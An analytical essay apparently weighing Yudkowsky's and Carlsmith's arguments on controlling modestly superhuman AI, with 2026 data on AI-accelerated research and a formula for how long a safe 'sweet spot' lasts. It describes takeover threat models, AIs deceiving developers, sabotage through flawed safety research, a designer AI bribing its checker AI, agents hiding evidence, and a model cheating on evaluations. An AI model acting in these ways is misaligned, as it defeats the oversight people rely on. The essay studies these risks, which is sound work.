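The case for futility applies to a modestly superhuman model only if the model is modestly superhuman on average but far ahead of humans in at least one ability that could take it most of the way to power. Its overseers would also have to be unable to remove that lead by slowing the model down or limiting its resources, and its plans would have to remain unrecognisable even to people who stopped and examined them. A model that merely thinks of things people overlook does not meet these conditions, although it is enough to make any list of takeover routes unreliable.

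The case for limiting options requires the model to be modest even in its *strongest* relevant abilities. In the time available, competent reviewers must be able to recognize that a dangerous plan is dangerous, or at least that they can't explain it. The model must also be unable to get around its weaknesses by choosing another route or recruiting someone to help.

Both definitions depend on the defenders as well as the model. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" of AIs that could not disempower humanity *given our countermeasures* but could still greatly help people cope with what comes next. The same model might be in that range at a company that reviews its work and restricts its access, but outside it at a company that runs thousands of copies without monitoring them. Yudkowsky's concession about relatively weak systems allows for such a range, though he doesn't expect it to last long.

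Test scores can't establish whether a current model belongs in this category. A developer would need to know whether reviewers, with the time and help they would actually have, can follow the model's best plans in the fields where it is strongest. A high score in mathematics is a good reason to check this.

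## Whether defences that hold for weaker models help with stronger ones

Suppose a company controls a modestly superhuman model by reviewing its work and restricting its access, and has good evidence that the model could not take over. Yudkowsky could accept this and still think the company had achieved very little, because he expects somebody to build a stronger model soon that the same defences would not contain. Carlsmith thinks the company could use the time, and the model, to prepare for stronger models.

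### Why one safe model is not enough

Yudkowsky argues in point 5 of MIRI's edition of his list that developers can't build a very weak system and declare victory, because more and more people will be able to build a stronger one. He remarks that a sponge is perfectly safe too, but building one doesn't stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. In point 4, he roughly estimates that five other developers will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can. He thinks that every large developer holding back would only delay the problem, because the chips and know-how would keep spreading.

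He therefore thinks the first developers with a powerful AI would have to carry out a *pivotal act*, which means using the AI to do something large enough to stop anyone else from building one that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but uses it as a mild overestimate of how much power the real act would take.

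Point 7 is the claim that there are no *weak* pivotal acts, meaning ones that an AI could perform while it was still too weak to be dangerous. If people could do the job themselves, they could start today without the AI. If they can't, because rivals about as capable as they are would resist, they need an AI that can do things they couldn't have worked out themselves, and they can't count on weakness to make such an AI safe.

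This argument leaves out work that people know how to do but can't do fast enough. A team of ten might need fifty years to find and repair the weaknesses in a country's hospital software, while a thousand copies of a model no better or faster than a team member might need six months. Carlsmith has several such uses in mind, including improving defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and filling the economy with so many competent, well-behaved AIs that a rogue one would find few easy gains left. None of these would stop the next developer, as Yudkowsky could point out, but they would make it harder for that developer's AI to win.

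Governments might also stop the next developer without any help from AI. According to *More Was Possible*, Collier's 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban owning more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. Companies train their best models on tens of thousands of GPUs. If countries enforced such a rule, nobody would need a pivotal act, and people could keep using weaker systems for as long as the rule lasted.

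In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for something much milder, a voluntary slowdown by all the leading AI laboratories. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

### Plans that people can check

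In point 30, Yudkowsky argues that a company can't use a powerful AI safely just by checking its plans before acting on them. If people can't yet carry out a pivotal act, the AI's plan for one must rely on something they don't know, so they can't work out everything the plan will do from their own knowledge. He concludes that an AI whose plans people can fully understand in advance is much weaker than humans in that field. He adds that nobody could fully check the plans of an equally clever person who was trying to fool them.

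People probably can't foresee all of a plan's effects, but defenders often need to be sure of only one thing. For example, a model might produce a mathematical proof that a piece of software never reveals a password. A simple program could check every line of the proof, even if no person could have found it. The proof wouldn't rule out other faults in the software, but defenders could rely on what it did prove, as long as it described the real software correctly.

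Nobody knows how to state "this AI will never turn on people" as a theorem, so a reviewer of a proposed alignment method has to judge arguments and experiments on weaker systems. An untrusted model could propose a method with a hidden flaw, which is one reason Anthropic includes deliberately poor safety research in its list of ways a model could commit sabotage. Point 30 is therefore much stronger for alignment research than for software security.

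### Problems that appear late

In point 13, Yudkowsky says he expects many of a superintelligence's alignment problems not to arise in systems too weak to be dangerous. His example is an AI that deliberately behaves well to deceive its developers. He doesn't know how early this problem appears compared with the others, so he guesses that it comes in the middle. If so, about half of the problems would first appear after the AI had begun to deceive people.

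Researchers could try to bring on the later problems early, in a laboratory. For this to work, they would have to foresee all the really dangerous ones, reproduce them, and find solutions that still worked on the real thing. If there were ten such problems, and researchers had an independent 90 per cent chance of dealing with each, they would deal with all ten with probability

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or about 35 per cent. Nobody knows the real number of problems or the real chances.

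Some weaker models have already shown deception, including the agents that tried to hide evidence in the incidents of summer 2026, so researchers can study at least a crude form of this problem while mistakes are survivable. That is encouraging, but if Yudkowsky's guess is right, about half of the problems have not appeared yet.

He also doubts that catching a weaker model would help much. In point 26, he writes that knowing a medium-strength system was planning to kill them would not tell people how to build a stronger one that wasn't. This is true, but people can change their behaviour when they learn that something is dangerous. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, that the time its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September. The growth picked up significantly after the company responded to the attack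 on Hugging Face. These are OpenAI's own figures, and they measure effort rather than results.

### A short stage or a long one

People who share Yudkowsky's outlook often expect AI to pass through the modest stage quickly. They argue that an AI that can do science about as well as people will soon do it far better. Go programs beat the world's best players only about a year after losing to weak professionals. Human brains did not evolve to do science, and most people can barely multiply two long numbers in their heads. Developers can also give an AI more computing power, which nobody can do for a scientist's brain.

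The argument gains force from the number of separate advantages an AI might have. Say there are five, such as speed and memory, and each has a 40 per cent chance of putting the AI far ahead by itself. If they are independent, the chance that none of them does so is only

0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

or 8 per cent. But they may not be independent. If progress in some science depends on experiments that take months, then thinking faster, remembering more and running extra copies could all run into the same delay.

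Collier points out that AIs have spent plenty of time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, though Yudkowsky once expected them to spend almost none. She thinks this matters a great deal for policy. The strict limits on chips that he and Soares propose follow from beliefs including that the danger will come from a single superintelligence which no other system can monitor or counter, and that it could improve its own code so much that its computing power would hardly matter.

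If AIs improve continuously instead, and several of them compete, researchers can learn about future systems by studying present ones. People may also catch some AIs seeking power and take precautions before any of them can win. Spending on testing and monitoring then makes more sense. Collier believes even relatively fast progress would give people more than one attempt, as long as it was continuous.

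In reply to an earlier version of the review, Yudkowsky said his arguments don't depend on a sudden leap. Collier disagrees, and each of them has a point. The claim that a rival will build something stronger doesn't require a leap, and even if AIs improve smoothly, there will be a first one that could win if it tried. But if that AI closely resembles its predecessor, defences that worked on the predecessor will have a fair chance of working again. Yudkowsky's near-certainty that they will fail is hard to justify unless something important changes abruptly.

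### Getting weaker models to do the work

Carlsmith uses "AI for AI safety" to mean getting help with safety from models in his "sweet spot", which are already very useful but can't yet take over. An important part of this is alignment research, which he discusses in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* If the first models in this range helped researchers align slightly stronger ones, those could help align the next, and people would need to rely less and less on limiting what the models could do.

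The sweet spot exists only if models become useful for this work before they become able to take over. The two abilities overlap, because skill at programming and planning helps with both. But a company can help create the sweet spot by running more copies of a model, which gets more useful work out of it, and by strengthening its countermeasures, which makes the same model less dangerous.

Some evidence suggests that models are currently weaker at the work needed here than at other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models on mathematics and programming by automatically rewarding correct answers, but this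 is harder to do for choosing a research direction, where success may be unclear or take a long time to confirm.

If this continues, AI will speed up the parts of research where a computer can check the answer, which will help capabilities more than alignment. Safety researchers also write a lot of code and run many experiments, so models can already save them time. But someone still has to decide whether an experiment's results apply to a superintelligence, and current models don't seem to help much with that.

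### Whether only a superintelligence can stop another

The handover from weaker models to stronger ones might fail at the last step. On one hypothesis, only another superintelligent agent, or a group of them, can stop a superintelligent agent from taking over. People would then have to build these defending agents before they knew how to contain a superintelligent agent. If the defending agents sided with the one they were meant to stop, they could take over together, so the defence would create a new takeover route.

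Yudkowsky writes in point 34 that if twenty superintelligences with different goals shared the world with humanity, they would naturally cooperate with one another and leave people out. Point 35 applies this to an AI that checks another AI's designs. Even if the two wanted quite different things, the designer could promise the checker half of everything in return for its approval. Superintelligences might be able to verify such promises by reasoning about each other's code, which people can't do.

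Carlsmith agrees that defenders would need superhuman help against a superintelligence, but he thinks they might get it without another system of that kind, by combining human labour with many weaker or more specialised AIs, some of which would not pursue goals of their own. For example, a program that only looks for errors in software might do this far better than any person, without being able to plan a takeover. Many almost-superintelligent reviewers might also be able to check one superintelligence, since checking is often easier than inventing.

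The hypothesis is least convincing where defence has a natural advantage, such as in software that people can prove secure, and more convincing for persuasion. Carlsmith thinks the sweet spot matters largely because it might last long enough to produce trusted AIs that are better than people.

### How fast models are improving

METR measures progress with a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent. According to Newsroom America, the horizon on METR's original chart doubled every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, so if today's best model could complete tasks that take a person one day, next year's could complete tasks that take eight days.

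The horizon is becoming harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated the model's attempts to cheat, which they detected more often than in any other public model they had tested with the same setup. In November, METR published a new assessment with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are advancing fast and getting harder to measure.

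METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about the pace of research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the company's index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

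METR is confident that Anthropic did not get this result by increasing its computing power faster than before. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considers that figure very uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives several reasons for caution. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's employees guessed that AI made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treats this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed doesn't translate directly into the company's. METR saw no major obstacle to further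 progress over the next twelve months, but has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about the obstacles several times.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the acceleration could show other developers how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, but removing the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

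According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unofficial summary of the report, the acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. If that is correct, either Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals or its index exaggerates the change.

Anthropic and METR have also disagreed about when to raise the alarm. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

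OpenAI has published estimates of how often its agents succeed at real research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI says people are still central to its research.

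In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that influential forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's chart or the scenario *AI 2027* would suggest. Real work is messier than a test with a definite answer. He uses hardly any data from Anthropic, because the company has not released as much detail.

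Naam's findings may be consistent with METR's. Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, and an assistant can speed up a project greatly even if it can't finish it alone. But *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI develops its own successors without human help, would require the long, unsupervised work that Naam says is lagging.

Some forecasters make much bolder claims than METR. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could meet an obstacle. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* quotes Eli Lifland, of the group behind *AI 2027*, as very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months. But an estimate of the current pace can't show how long it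 will last, and doubling the speed of research with people in charge is very different from doing the research without them.

### What speed would favour each side

The length of the sweet spot depends on how fast defences improve as well as how fast models do. Let G be the gap between a model that has just become useful for safety work and one that could beat the defences of that time, measured in months of progress at the old pace. If models improve at r times that pace, and better defences push the danger level up at s times that pace, the sweet spot lasts

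T = G / (r − s) months

as long as r is greater than s. If defences improve at least as fast as models, it doesn't end.

Nobody knows G. If it were 12 months, the sweet spot would last this long:

| Pace of models (r) | Defences stand still (s = 0) | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 24 months | no end |
| 2 | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 4 months | 4.8 months | 6 months |

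METR's uncertainty about Anthropic alone makes a large difference to how much time defenders would have. If s is 0.5, they would have 15 months at a pace of 1.3 and less than 5 months at a pace of 3.

If AI doubles the speed of both kinds of progress, defenders have half the time but get the same amount of work done. For example, moving from r = 1 and s = 0.5 to r = 2 and s = 1 cuts the time from 24 months to 12. Defenders get less done if AI speeds up model progress more than safety work. Some tasks, such as passing a law or constructing a secure building, take a fixed time however much help people have, so for those a shorter period is worse even if safety work speeds up equally.

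The formula treats ability as a single number and assumes a steady pace, so it leaves out the sudden changes that sceptics fear most. It also applies to each developer separately. A careful company might keep its models in the sweet spot for two years while a careless company's models leave it after three months, which is the situation Yudkowsky describes in point 5. The careful company's work would then help only if the careless one adopted it or the rest of the world had become hard enough to attack.

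Yudkowsky's case is therefore strongest if AI soon takes over the research that makes models more capable, so that r keeps rising, and if a rival is only months behind. Carlsmith's is strongest if progress stays gradual for several years, or if developers deliberately slow down once they have models worth using for safety. The order in which models gain new abilities also matters. Models that can design tests METR's staff find useful, but can't yet develop their successors alone, could help people prepare. If models learn to develop their successors first, people may have to judge the safety of much stronger systems with little more help than they have now.
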